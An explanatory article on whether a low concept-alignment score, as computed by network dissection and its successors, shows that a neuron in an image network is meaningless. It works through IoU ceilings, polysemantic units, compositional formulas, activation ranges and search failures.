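# Does a low alignment score show that a neuron is meaningless?

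## What an alignment score measures, and four claims a low score might support

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of many small arithmetic operations whose settings, called weights, are learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer. One old way to study a network is to examine its parts one at a time and ask what each responds to. An alignment score measures how closely a part's activity coincides with something people have a word for, such as dogs or stripes. Researchers often call low-scoring parts "uninterpretable", which makes it easy to conclude that those parts mean nothing or do nothing. Whether a low score supports that conclusion depends on how the score is calculated.

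A *unit* is a single number that the network computes on the way to its answer, and its value for a given input is its *activation*. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for a single neuron, a channel of an image network, or a weighted sum of several neurons, since each yields one number that depends on the input. A *concept* is a property that people can name and mark in data. The *annotation set* is the fixed list of concepts that have labels, and the *probe dataset* is the collection of labelled inputs that researchers run through the network to test its units. The probe dataset is usually not the data the network was trained on, and its labels play no part in the network's own task.

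Before alignment scores, researchers inspected neurons by eye. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers in the mid-2010s went through the neurons of text networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. This approach does not scale to large image networks, which have thousands of units, and people disagree about what they see in them.

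### Network dissection, step by step

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the job for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. A convolutional unit applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, so it produces a grid of activations, one per position. *Network Dissection* treats each unit as if somebody had built it to outline one kind of thing in a picture, and measures how well it does that. The probe dataset was Broden, a collection of images labelled for 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. The procedure has six steps.

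1. Run every image of the probe dataset through the network and record the unit's grid of activations, its *activation map*.
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all images, and find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of them. Each unit gets its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image, filling in the new pixels by interpolation between neighbouring grid values. Pixels at or above the threshold form the unit's mask.
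4. For each of the 1,197 concepts, compare the mask with the pixels that carry the concept's label, and compute the intersection over union.
5. Keep the concept with the highest score as the unit's label.
6. Call the unit a detector for that concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

Step 3 can enlarge the map considerably. In the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, one of the classifiers tested, the map for a 224 by 224 pixel image is a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell stands for a block 16 pixels wide. On such a grid, the 0.5% rule means that a unit exceeds its threshold on about one cell per image on average, though it may do so on a dozen cells of one image and on none in the next ten.

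Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where unit and concept are both present, divided by the area where at least one of them is. For unit $k$ and concept $c$,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the unit's mask on image $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels with the label $c$, and the bars count pixels. The score is 1 if mask and label coincide everywhere and 0 if they never touch.

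This invented example uses one image of 6 by 6 pixels. D marks a pixel that is only labeled "dog", U marks one that is only in the unit's mask, and B marks one that is both.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  D  D  .  .  .
.  D  B  B  U  .
.  D  B  B  U  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
```

Eight pixels are labeled "dog" and six are in the mask. Four are in both and ten are in at least one, so the IoU for "dog" is 4/10 = 0.4. A pixel can have several labels. Suppose "brown" covers 20 pixels of the same image, including all six in the mask. Its IoU is only 6/20 = 0.3, so the unit keeps the label "dog", even though two of the mask's pixels lie outside the dog.

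The sums in the formula run over the whole dataset before the division. If a second image shows a dog on ten pixels and the unit stays below its threshold throughout, the intersection remains 4, the union grows to 20, and the IoU for "dog" drops to 0.2. (For each concept, the authors left out images that had no labels of the relevant category, so that a picture which nobody had annotated for objects would not count against an object unit.)

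The formula can be applied to more than pixels. Oikarinen and colleagues write it as the probability that concept and activity occur together, divided by the probability that at least one occurs. They illustrate it with a unit active on pets, tested on six whole images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The IoU is 0.67 for "dog", 0.33 for "cat", 0.5 for "animal" and 1 for "pet". They also tested 18 ways of scoring a match by deleting half of a correct concept's labels, or by adding as many wrong ones, to see whether the score fell. IoU was among the five that passed both tests. It is therefore a respectable measure of match, despite the limits on how high a unit with a clear pattern can score.

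Scores in practice are far lower than in the toy examples. On the method's project page, Bau and colleagues show thirty units picked as detectors for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293. Even a unit chosen for display may therefore score only slightly above the cut-off.

### What "uninterpretable" means in this method

The original Network Dissection paper defines interpretability as alignment with a set of human concepts, and the longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), keeps that definition. Calling a unit "uninterpretable" in this sense means that it aligns poorly with the concepts in that set. The original paper also notes that if a unit matches a human concept that is absent from Broden, "then it will not score well for interpretability", so a low score does not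 rule out a match with some other human concept.

The authors used the 0.04 cut-off to compare whole networks and training methods by the number of different concepts their units matched. They also used it to compare a layer's own units with random mixtures of those units. They noted that a different cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of the networks much the same. This is a good reason to trust the cut-off for ranking networks, but it doesn't justify using it to judge a single unit, whose status may flip when the cut-off changes.

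*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) changed other parts of the method as well. It raised the share of positions above the threshold from 0.5% to 1%, replaced the hand-made labels with the output of a segmentation model (a second network that marks objects in images), and enlarged the list to 1,825 concepts, but kept the 4% cut-off. A unit with unchanged weights could therefore count as a detector under one version and not the other.

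Later work made this inference despite the 2017 caveat against it. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), Oikarinen and Weng used an image-and-text model in place of pixel labels, chose a similarity cut-off of 0.16, and found that 69.7% of the neurons in one network and 77.8% in another scored above it. They concluded that around 20–30% of neurons lack a simple explanation for what they do and are "uninterpretable". Concluding that a neuron has no simple explanation because no description scored above 0.16 requires assuming that the search was thorough, and the cut-off does not show that it was. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) counts interpretable neurons with the same kind of score and finds, as one would expect, that a high enough cut-off leaves none.

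Researchers still match neurons to lists of predefined concepts. The tool *ConceptTracer* (2026) does this for single neurons, using two measures from information theory. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) examined 64 neurons and confirmed labels for 32 of them using one annotated dataset. The same procedure had earlier confirmed 19 using another dataset. The two runs also used different networks, so the change of dataset alone may not explain the gap. It would be odd to conclude from either run that the remaining neurons had no meaning.

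### Four claims

"This unit is uninterpretable" can stand for at least four different claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is *no match*, meaning that no concept in this annotation set coincides well enough with the unit's strongest activity, on this probe dataset and at this cut-off. A low score establishes this directly, because this is what the procedure computes. For example, Zhou and colleagues cite "the corner of a room" as a hard-to-name concept missing from Broden. A unit that responds to the corners of rooms would therefore fail to match, although a person looking through its top images would probably spot the pattern within a minute.

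*No nameable concept* is a much stronger claim, since it covers every property that people could name, not only those on the list. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This standard is generous, and the concepts that meet it change over time. "Smartphone" would have failed it a hundred years ago. The claim may still be true of some units. Freiesleben discusses evidence that image networks pick up texture structures that help with classification but that people do not use as concepts. A unit that responded to one of these would be an example, at least until somebody learned to see the texture and named it.

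Another claim is that the unit has *no regular response*. Taken literally, this is hard to satisfy, because a trained network is normally a fixed function and the same image always produces the same activation. A sensible reading is that the unit's activity on new inputs cannot be predicted from the inputs already seen, or that its activity does not vary with the input at all. The clearest example is a dead unit, whose output is always zero, so no threshold can separate the top 0.5% of its activations from the rest. *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019), a study of networks that process text, calls the units that matched no concept (fewer than 10% in every layer) "non-interpretable" and lists dead units as one of several possible reasons.

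*No role* is the claim that the unit makes no difference to the network's output. This is true of a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, since nothing later in the network depends on it. Researchers test the claim with ablation, in which they switch the unit off or fix its value and see what changes.

If the standard for a match is held fixed, the claims about inputs form a chain of implications. A unit with no regular response matches no nameable concept, and a unit that matches no nameable concept matches nothing on a list of such concepts. The reverse implications don't hold, and a low score corresponds to the weakest claim, that the unit matches nothing on the list. The claim of *no role* neither implies the others nor follows from them. The invented units below show the combinations, assuming the annotation set contains "dog" but no term for the corner of a room.

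| Unit | No match | No nameable concept | No regular response | No role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to corners of rooms; later layers use it | true | false | false | false |
| Responds to a texture nobody can name; later layers use it | true | true | false | false |
| Always outputs 5; later layers add this in | true | true | true | false |
| Always outputs 0 | true | true | true | true |
| Responds to dogs; all outgoing weights are zero | false | false | false | true |

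A real network could contain a unit that always outputs 5. It acts as a fixed offset to the next layer, so switching it off shifts the output even though its activation carries no information about the input.

Freiesleben makes the same separation in his account of when part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or manipulating it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. An alignment score is evidence only about the first condition. Bau and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2020 paper. When a unit activates on trees, they ask whether this is a spurious correlation or a causal role, and they answer the question by forcing units to output zero.

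There is evidence from real networks that a unit can track a category without playing a matching role in the network. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that networks with random weights contain units selective for faces, and units selective for 39 of 1,000 other object classes. Because the networks were untrained, these units had not acquired any role in recognising the categories they tracked. Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba's *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) recounts an earlier finding that, in trained classifiers, removing units selective for one class reduces overall accuracy no more than removing other units.

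These claims are logically independent, but in practice they go together to some degree. When Bau and colleagues removed units of VGG-16 one at a time in the 2020 study, the units that ranked among the most important for many scene classes tended to have higher IoU scores than units important to one class or none. In that network, a low score is therefore some evidence that a unit has a narrower role, but poor evidence that it has no role, because the low scorers include units whose removal lowers the network's accuracy on a single class.

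## How a unit with a clear pattern can still score low

A unit can score below the 0.04 cut-off even on an annotated concept that it tracks precisely. IoU divides the overlap of two areas by their union, so if one area is much larger than the other, the score stays low even when the smaller area lies entirely inside the larger.

### The ceiling and the chance level

Say that a unit *fires* at a pixel if that pixel belongs to its mask. Let $q$ be the fraction of pixels on which the unit fires, $p$ the fraction that the concept covers, and $i$ the fraction where both are present. Then

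$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{i}{p + q - i}$$

A larger overlap raises the numerator and lowers the denominator, so the score peaks when the overlap is as large as it can be. The overlap cannot exceed the smaller of the two areas. Setting $i = \min(p,q)$ leaves the larger area in the denominator, which gives the ceiling:

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}$$

*Network Dissection* sets each unit's threshold so that $q$ is about 0.005. For any concept with $p$ larger than that, the highest possible score is $0.005/p$, which falls to the cut-off of 0.04 when $p$ reaches 0.125. No unit can therefore exceed the cut-off on a concept that covers 12.5% or more of the pixels, even if its whole mask lies on the concept.

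Very small concepts, those that cover less than 0.02% of all pixels, run into the same limit. Suppose an object appears in 100 of 50,000 images and fills 5% of each. It covers 0.01% of all pixels, a fiftieth of the area on which the unit has to fire. At least 98% of the unit's mask must then fall outside the object, so the score cannot exceed 0.02.

A unit that fired at random, with no relation to the concept, would have an average overlap of about $pq$. Its score would be about

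$$\frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

This value is always below $q$, so at the 0.5% threshold the chance level is under 0.005 for every concept. The cut-off is at least eight times that, so many scores that count as failures are well above chance.

Suppose a concept covers 10% of the pixels and a unit fires on 0.5%. The chance level is about 0.005 and the ceiling is 0.05. Suppose the unit scores 0.03 and fails. Solving the first formula for the overlap gives $i = 0.03 \times 0.105 / 1.03 \approx 0.0031$. Dividing by $q$ gives the share of firing pixels that lie on the concept, which is about 61%, compared with 10% if the unit fired at random. Most people who looked at this unit's mask would say it was related to the concept.

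The table repeats the calculation for other concept sizes, with $q$ fixed at 0.005. The last column gives the share of the mask that must lie on the concept for the unit to reach 0.04.

| Concept covers | Chance level | Ceiling | Share of mask needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of pixels | 0.003 | 1 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.1 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.025 | impossible |

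The precision a unit needs to pass a single cut-off therefore depends heavily on how many pixels the concept covers. A unit with only one-eighth of its mask on the concept can pass if the concept covers 1% of the pixels, but a unit with three-quarters of its mask on the concept fails if the concept covers 10%.

### Common colours

Colours are the concepts whose scores this ceiling is most likely to limit. Bau and colleagues gave every pixel in Broden one of eleven colour names, and the average colour occurs in 59,250 images, against 491 for the average object. Since the eleven shares add up to 100%, the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels and has a ceiling of about 0.055. The more common colours have lower ceilings. If the four rarest together covered 10% of the pixels, the other seven would average 12.9%, and at least one of them would cover too many pixels for any unit that fires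 on 0.5% to reach the 0.04 cutoff.

Some units still pass on colours. Bau and colleagues report that colour and texture labels dominate the two lowest layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The ceiling limits scores for the most common colours, and it can also lead to a unit getting the wrong label. Imagine a unit that fires only on green pixels, with a mask covering 0.5% of the dataset's area, where green covers 15% and grass covers 3%. Its IoU for "green" is 0.005/0.15, or 0.033, which fails. If the unit prefers bright greens and 40% of its mask lies on grass, its IoU for "grass" is about 0.061, which passes. The unit then counts as a grass detector, although its mask is entirely green and mostly not on grass.

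These figures depend on $q$ being 0.005, which holds over all images pooled. For each concept, however, the formula sums only over images that have at least one label from the concept's category, and a unit may fire more or less often on those images. Colour labels are on every image, so the figure holds for colours. Texture labels come from a separate collection with an average of 140 images for each of 47 textures. A unit that fires on 2% of the pixels in that collection could pass on a texture covering up to half of those pixels. For a unit that fires on 0.1%, the limit would be 2.5%. Finding a unit's real ceiling therefore requires measuring $q$ separately for each category.

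### What enlarging the activation map costs

The 12.5% limit is also approximate because the method computes the threshold on the small activation map but applies it to the enlarged one. Interpolation keeps a cell's exact value only at the cell's centre and blends it with neighbouring values everywhere else.

In VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid, each cell covers 256 pixels. If one cell exceeds the threshold and its neighbours are all zero, the mask around it covers about $1024\,(1 - c + c \ln c)$ pixels, where $c$ is the threshold divided by the cell's activation. A cell only 10% above the threshold leaves a mask of about 4 pixels, and a cell at twice the threshold leaves about 157. At ten times the threshold, the mask covers nearly 700 pixels, far more than the cell itself. The unit's mask may therefore cover much less or much more than 0.5% of the image area, and its ceiling changes accordingly.

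Enlargement also blurs the position of the mask. Suppose a unit detects a square object perfectly, but its mask spreads half a cell, or 8 pixels, beyond each edge. The IoU on that image is $(64/80)^2 = 0.64$ if the object is 64 pixels wide, but 0.25 if it is 16 pixels wide. It is even lower for thin objects such as lamp posts. A cell's activation also depends on a region of the image much wider than the cell, called its receptive field, so the most active cell may lie beside the object that activated it.

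These losses matter most when the highest possible score is already low. On the concept that covers 10% of the pixels, a unit needs 81% of its mask on the concept to pass. If blurring pushes a quarter of an otherwise perfect mask over the concept's edges, the score drops from 0.05 to 0.037 and the unit fails.

### Two thresholds, and what "insensitive" refers to

Bau and colleagues call their results insensitive to the IoU threshold, by which they mean the ranking of the networks. That ranking can stay the same even when many units gain or lose their status as detectors. Suppose network A has 50 units with an IoU above 0.04 and 80 above 0.03, while network B has 30 and 50. Network A has more detectors at either threshold, but 50 units across the two networks count as detectors only at the lower one.

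The remark also concerns only the cut-off on the score. The other threshold, which sets how strongly a unit must respond to count as firing, changes the highest score the unit can reach for a given concept. The 2020 version raised the share of positions that count as firing from 0.5% to 1%, which doubled the limit on concept size from 12.5% to 25%. The unit with 61% of its mask on a 10% concept scores 0.03 under the old rule. Under the new rule, it would score 0.059 if the added pixels were equally precise. It would still pass if the share of its mask on the concept fell to 43%. Whether the share would stay high enough depends on the unit's activity below the top 0.5%, which the original score ignores.

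There may be no single activation threshold that works well for all neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the threshold as a setting to tune on a small sample of neurons, and they remark that one good value for all of them is hard to find.

### Why IoU passes the sanity checks anyway

IoU nevertheless passed both label tests that Oikarinen and colleagues ran, which check whether a score falls when the labels are made less accurate, not where its ceiling is. The Missing Labels Test deletes half of the labels to imitate a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The Extra Labels Test adds wrong labels to imitate a description that is too broad. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests, on both real and simulated neurons. The real neurons came from eight settings, including image classifiers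 and language models.

The measures that passed were IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve and the F1-score. The F1-score always ranks candidates in the same order as IoU, since it equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$. The share of a neuron's top inputs that show the concept, which is what human raters usually judge, failed completely on extra labels because adding labels can never lower it. Plain accuracy failed because most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron, and those inputs almost entirely determine the score.

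A measure can pass both checks and still have a low ceiling. The simulated neurons match their concepts exactly, so $p$ equals $q$, the ceiling is 1, and IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 in either check. Nobody knows the correct concept for a hidden neuron, so the researchers defined it as the concept with the highest IoU at the 0.5% threshold. This tends to exclude concepts too large to score well. For neurons with known concepts, they tuned the threshold.

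IoU can fail the Missing Labels Test on a unit that fires on far fewer inputs than its concept covers. For example, if a unit fires on 0.5% of inputs, all of them within a concept that covers 20%, its IoU is 0.025. Deleting half of the labels lowers the IoU to 0.0244, which is less than the 0.001 drop the test requires. In the paper's experiments, IoU passed this test for 93.6% of neurons on average, but for only 56.8% in the final layer of a scene classifier, where correlation passed for 99.1%. A mismatch in size is one possible explanation, but the paper does not trace the cause. Oikarinen and colleagues present the checks as a minimum and state that passing them does not guarantee a good measure.

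### Correlation and the area under the ROC curve

Correlation is the main alternative among the measures that passed. It compares the unit's activation with the presence of the concept across all inputs and needs no threshold. Its chance level is 0 for a concept of any size. Another alternative is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen input without it. Its chance level is always 0.5.

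Neither measure helps much if it is computed from the mask alone. The table shows all three measures for the earlier illustration, in which the concept covers 10% of the pixels and the unit fires on 0.5%. AUC counts a tie as half.

| Measure, from the mask alone | Chance level | Unit with 61% of its mask on the concept | Perfectly precise unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
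| AUC | 0.5 | 0.514 | 0.525 |

AUC barely changes because the mask misses at least 95% of the concept. The gain comes from using the full range of activations. If a unit responds even slightly more to every pixel of a common colour than to any other pixel, its AUC is 1, however much area the colour covers. But a unit that responds to only a few of those pixels, and has the same activation everywhere else, has a low AUC even without a threshold.

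Oikarinen and colleagues compared the measures on neurons whose concept was known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They scored every pairing of neuron and concept and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones. A perfect ranking would get 1, and guessing would get close to 0. Correlation averaged 0.88, IoU averaged 0.81, and AUC, as defined above, averaged 0.76. Cosine similarity did almost as well as correlation, but its score fell sharply on one set of neurons when the researchers added 1 to every activation, a change that the next layer could easily cancel.

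The detailed results also suggest that mixed concept sizes partly explain IoU's lower scores. IoU scored 0.999 on a thousand output neurons of an image classifier, each matched to a class that makes up 0.1% of the images. Adding 400 neurons for broader groups of classes lowered IoU's score to 0.88 and correlation's to 0.94. One activation threshold cannot suit both a class and a group many times its size. The second task is also harder for any measure, because a class is easy to confuse with the group that contains it, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the ceiling.

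### AUC in practice, and the significance of a label

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, a labelling method based on AUC. INVERT reduces a convolutional unit's grid of activations to one number per image, usually the average, and picks the concept with the highest AUC. It therefore doesn't need pixel labels, but *CoSy* (2024), a later paper on evaluating neuron descriptions, points out that it still requires a labelled dataset and more computation than *CLIP-Dissect*.

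Bykov and colleagues compared INVERT with network dissection on output neurons with known classes. On ResNet18, an image classifier, network dissection named the right class for 19.2% of the neurons and INVERT for 73.2%. The gaps were similar on two other classifiers. These neurons have a clear meaning, so the wrong answers are failures of the method. The test was hard for network dissection, however, because the neurons produce one number per image instead of a map, and the researchers had to make pixel labels from rectangular boxes drawn around the objects. The 0.5% threshold probably hurt as well. It selects 100 of the 20,000 images used, but an average class would have only about 20, so even a perfect class neuron would count as firing on about 80 images of other classes. On two networks that do produce maps, network dissection was right for about 95% of the neurons, and INVERT was equal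 or slightly better.

AUC has its own bias towards narrow concepts. For one ResNet18 neuron, Bykov and colleagues found an AUC of 0.96 for a description covering three kinds of large vehicle, or 0.3% of the images. When they required a description to cover at least 1% of the images, the best AUC was 0.82. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same bias in their checks. Deleting half of a rare concept's labels hardly changes this version of AUC, because the mislabelled images are far outnumbered by the thousands that never had the concept. The measure therefore failed the Missing Labels Test.

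AUC has a standard significance test because it is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney statistic, which tests whether two groups of numbers come from the same distribution. Bykov and colleagues used this test because they worried that the small positive scores typical of IoU might arise by chance. For one neuron, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, meaning that a difference at least as large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The labels that INVERT selected for the same neuron all had p-values below 0.005.

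A small p-value shows that an association exists, but the association can be very weak. In a set of 50,000 images, a concept present in 5,000 of them is significant at the usual 0.05 level once its AUC passes about 0.508. Choosing the best of many candidate labels can also produce a significant result by chance. If a unit's activations were random numbers and the candidates were 1,000 classes with 50 images each, any one class would need an AUC of about 0.58 to look significant, but the best of the thousand would reach about 0.63 on average.

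The same caution applies to the unit with an IoU of 0.03. A score six times the chance level would be strong evidence for a concept chosen in advance, but it is weaker evidence here because the search picked the best match from 1,197 concepts. A fairer baseline is the best score the same search finds after the unit's activation maps are shuffled among the images.

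## Units that respond to several different things

Because network dissection labels each unit with a single concept, it puts polysemantic units at a disadvantage. A *polysemantic unit* responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, and when the method scores any one of them, the part of the mask that lies on the others counts as error. (One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.)

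Take an invented unit that fires on 0.5% of pixels. Its mask lies in equal parts on dogs, staircases, lamps and boats, which never share a pixel and each cover 3% of the dataset. The overlap with each concept is 0.125% of the pixels, so the score for any one of them is

$$\frac{0.00125}{0.03 + 0.005 - 0.00125} \approx 0.037$$

and the unit fails. The description "dog OR staircase OR lamp OR boat" covers 12% of the pixels and contains the whole mask. Its score is 0.005/0.12, or about 0.042, and the unit passes. Every firing pixel lay on one of the four concepts in both calculations.

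The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of concepts. The last column drops the 3% assumption and gives the size each concept must stay below for the unit to pass on one of them alone.

| Concepts sharing the mask | IoU for one concept | IoU for all, joined by OR | Size limit for passing on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.042 | 2.75% |
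| 8 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 1.1% |

With eight concepts, the unit fails even when scored against the correct list, because the list covers 24% of the pixels and the maximum possible score is low for concepts that large. Joining concepts by OR helps much more when they are small. If each of four concepts covers only 0.2% of the pixels, the score rises from 0.22 for one to 0.63 for all four. But that unit would have passed on one concept alone, and network dissection would have labeled it a lamp detector, for example, even though three-quarters of its mask lay on other things. The one-concept rule can therefore fail a polysemantic unit or pass it under a label that describes only a fraction of what it does.

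### Formulas in place of single labels

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended network dissection to *compositional explanations*, which are formulas that join concepts by AND, OR and NOT. One example from their paper is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A formula picks out a set of pixels just as a single concept does, so its IoU follows from the same calculation. The number of formulas is far too large to test them all, so they used beam search, which keeps a short list of the best candidates and builds only on those:

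1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using each of the logical operations, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best of the new formulas.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length, counted in concepts, and report the best one found.

With a maximum formula length of 1, this method is ordinary network dissection. Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, using 1,105 concepts and the usual 0.5% threshold. The mean IoU rose by 68%, from 0.059 at a maximum length of 1 to 0.099 at 10, with little further gain from longer formulas. Some increase is to be expected because adding candidates can't lower the best score, and long formulas may also fit noise.

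Unit 106 responds to more than its single label suggests. Network dissection labelled it a "bullring" detector, with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts scored 0.12, and one of ten scored 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and other grounds, and excludes football fields and railings. Most people would call this a detector of sports grounds that oddly leaves out football fields. The "bullring" label had passed the cut-off, so a user of network dissection would have had no reason to doubt it.

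Single labels also made different units look alike. With formulas of length 1, fifteen of the 512 units were labeled "pool table" and twelve were labeled "house". At length 3, two units had the formula "pool table OR arcade machine OR slot machine", and others combined pool tables with golf courses. The share of labels that belonged to only one unit rose from 42% to 97%, although longer formulas would differ more often anyway.

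Mu and Andreas then read the length-10 formulas of 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, firing for at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88, 50 had formulas whose words clearly belonged together, such as kinds of tower. Another 10 responded to a special case of a concept, such as water that is not blue. The remaining 28, including a unit for vertical rails, had formulas whose words seemed unrelated until one looked at the images. Someone who read only the formulas might have counted those 28 as polysemantic too, raising the share from 31% to 53%.

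### What units do below their strongest activations

Both methods consider only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) also examined the rest in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. For each unit, they collected all non-zero activations over the dataset and sorted them into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups numbers that are close together. The lowest and highest values in each group are the ends of an *activation range*, and the mask for that range contains the pixels where the activation falls inside it. They then used beam search to find the best formula of up to three concepts for each mask.

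The weakest ranges often had formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas recurred across many units. To find out why, La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, where every range of every unit got a formula of this kind. They concluded that the search returns these formulas as default labels when activity has no specific relation to the concepts, and they called ranges with such labels *unspecialized*.

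The table shows the mean IoU for each range and how many ranges were unspecialized. The ResNet-18 layer ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so its weakest activations are in range 1. The DenseNet-161 layer has no ReLU, and its values nearest zero are in range 3.

| Range, lowest to highest | ResNet-18: mean IoU | ResNet-18: unspecialized | DenseNet-161: mean IoU | DenseNet-161: unspecialized |
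|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 93% | 0.14 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 0.26 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 0.26 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.20 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0% | 0.11 | 5% |

In both networks, scores are highest in the activation ranges where units respond least specifically. The sizes of the areas being compared can explain this. Suppose a range covers a third of all pixels and a union of common colours covers half. If the two are unrelated, they overlap on a sixth of the pixels, and the IoU is 0.25. A random match at the bottom of the activation scale can therefore score six times the cut-off, while a specific response at the top often barely reaches it, if at all. Scores from different ranges can be compared only after each is checked against the score expected by chance.

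Many ResNet-18 units became more specific as activation rose above the unspecialized ranges. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly particular settings. Unit 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks, which have no obvious connection, in different activation ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and counted a unit as polysemantic unless the labels of all its ranges were related. About 85% were polysemantic by this standard.

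This standard is much stricter than the one that gave 31%, because one unrelated label at any level of activation makes a unit polysemantic. The result also depends on whether default labels count as unrelated. If "black OR blue OR grey" counted as unrelated to streets, at most about 7% of ResNet-18 units could have passed, since the lowest range was unspecialized in 93% of them. The 15% figure suggests that the inspectors overlooked at least some default labels. La Rosa and colleagues call the evaluation subjective and the numbers an indication.

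The network also uses weaker activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided activations into five ranges and masked one range at a time. The prediction changed in 9.7% of cases for the lowest range and in 11.6% to 13.8% for the other four. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations, the usual threshold, changed it in 12.9%. Analyzing only the top 0.5% therefore leaves out activations that affect the output about as often.

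The choice of range also affects the kind of label a unit gets. As La Rosa and colleagues lowered the threshold, colours became more common among the labels and objects became rarer. The ceiling on large concepts would produce this effect, because lowering the threshold enlarges the mask, which raises the ceiling. La Rosa and colleagues reject size as the explanation because colours and objects have similar average areas. They conclude that units recognise different concepts at different levels of activation, though both explanations could be true.

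### When the search misses the best formula

A unit may score low because the search never tried the best description, even though every concept in that description is on the list. Beam search is prone to this because it discards candidates early and cannot return to them.

Suppose a unit fires exactly on surfaces that are both metal and round, which make up 0.5% of all pixels. Metal covers 10% of the dataset and round things cover 12%, so their IoU scores are 0.05 and 0.042. Ten kinds of object, such as coins and pans, each cover 0.5% of the dataset and contain a tenth of the unit's mask, so each scores 0.053. These ten fill the beam, so "metal" and "round" drop out and the search never tests "metal AND round", which has an IoU of 1.

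La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, measured how often beam search misses the best formula in real networks. With nearly 1,200 concepts and three logical operations, there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, and a plain beam search scored around 54,000 of them per unit. Their algorithm calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that each partial formula could reach with more concepts added. It explores the most promising formulas first and discards a formula once its upper limit falls below another's lower limit. Because it never discards a formula that could still be the best, it is certain to find the best one available. It took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as the plain beam search.

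With Broden, whose concepts often overlap, beam search missed the optimal formula for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. Most of the differences involved both the concepts and the score, and many of the formulas contained AND or AND NOT. Where the two searches disagreed, the optimal formulas raised the mean IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. Failures as extreme as the metal example must therefore be rare in these networks, but a small improvement can still move a unit across a fixed cut-off. For one unit, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the optimal formula, "(white AND table) OR sink", uses the same three concepts and scores 0.040.

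Beam search and the optimal search sometimes returned different formulas with the same score. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so nobody can check this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which does not exclude them. Two formulas with identical scores can therefore lead to different predictions about new images.

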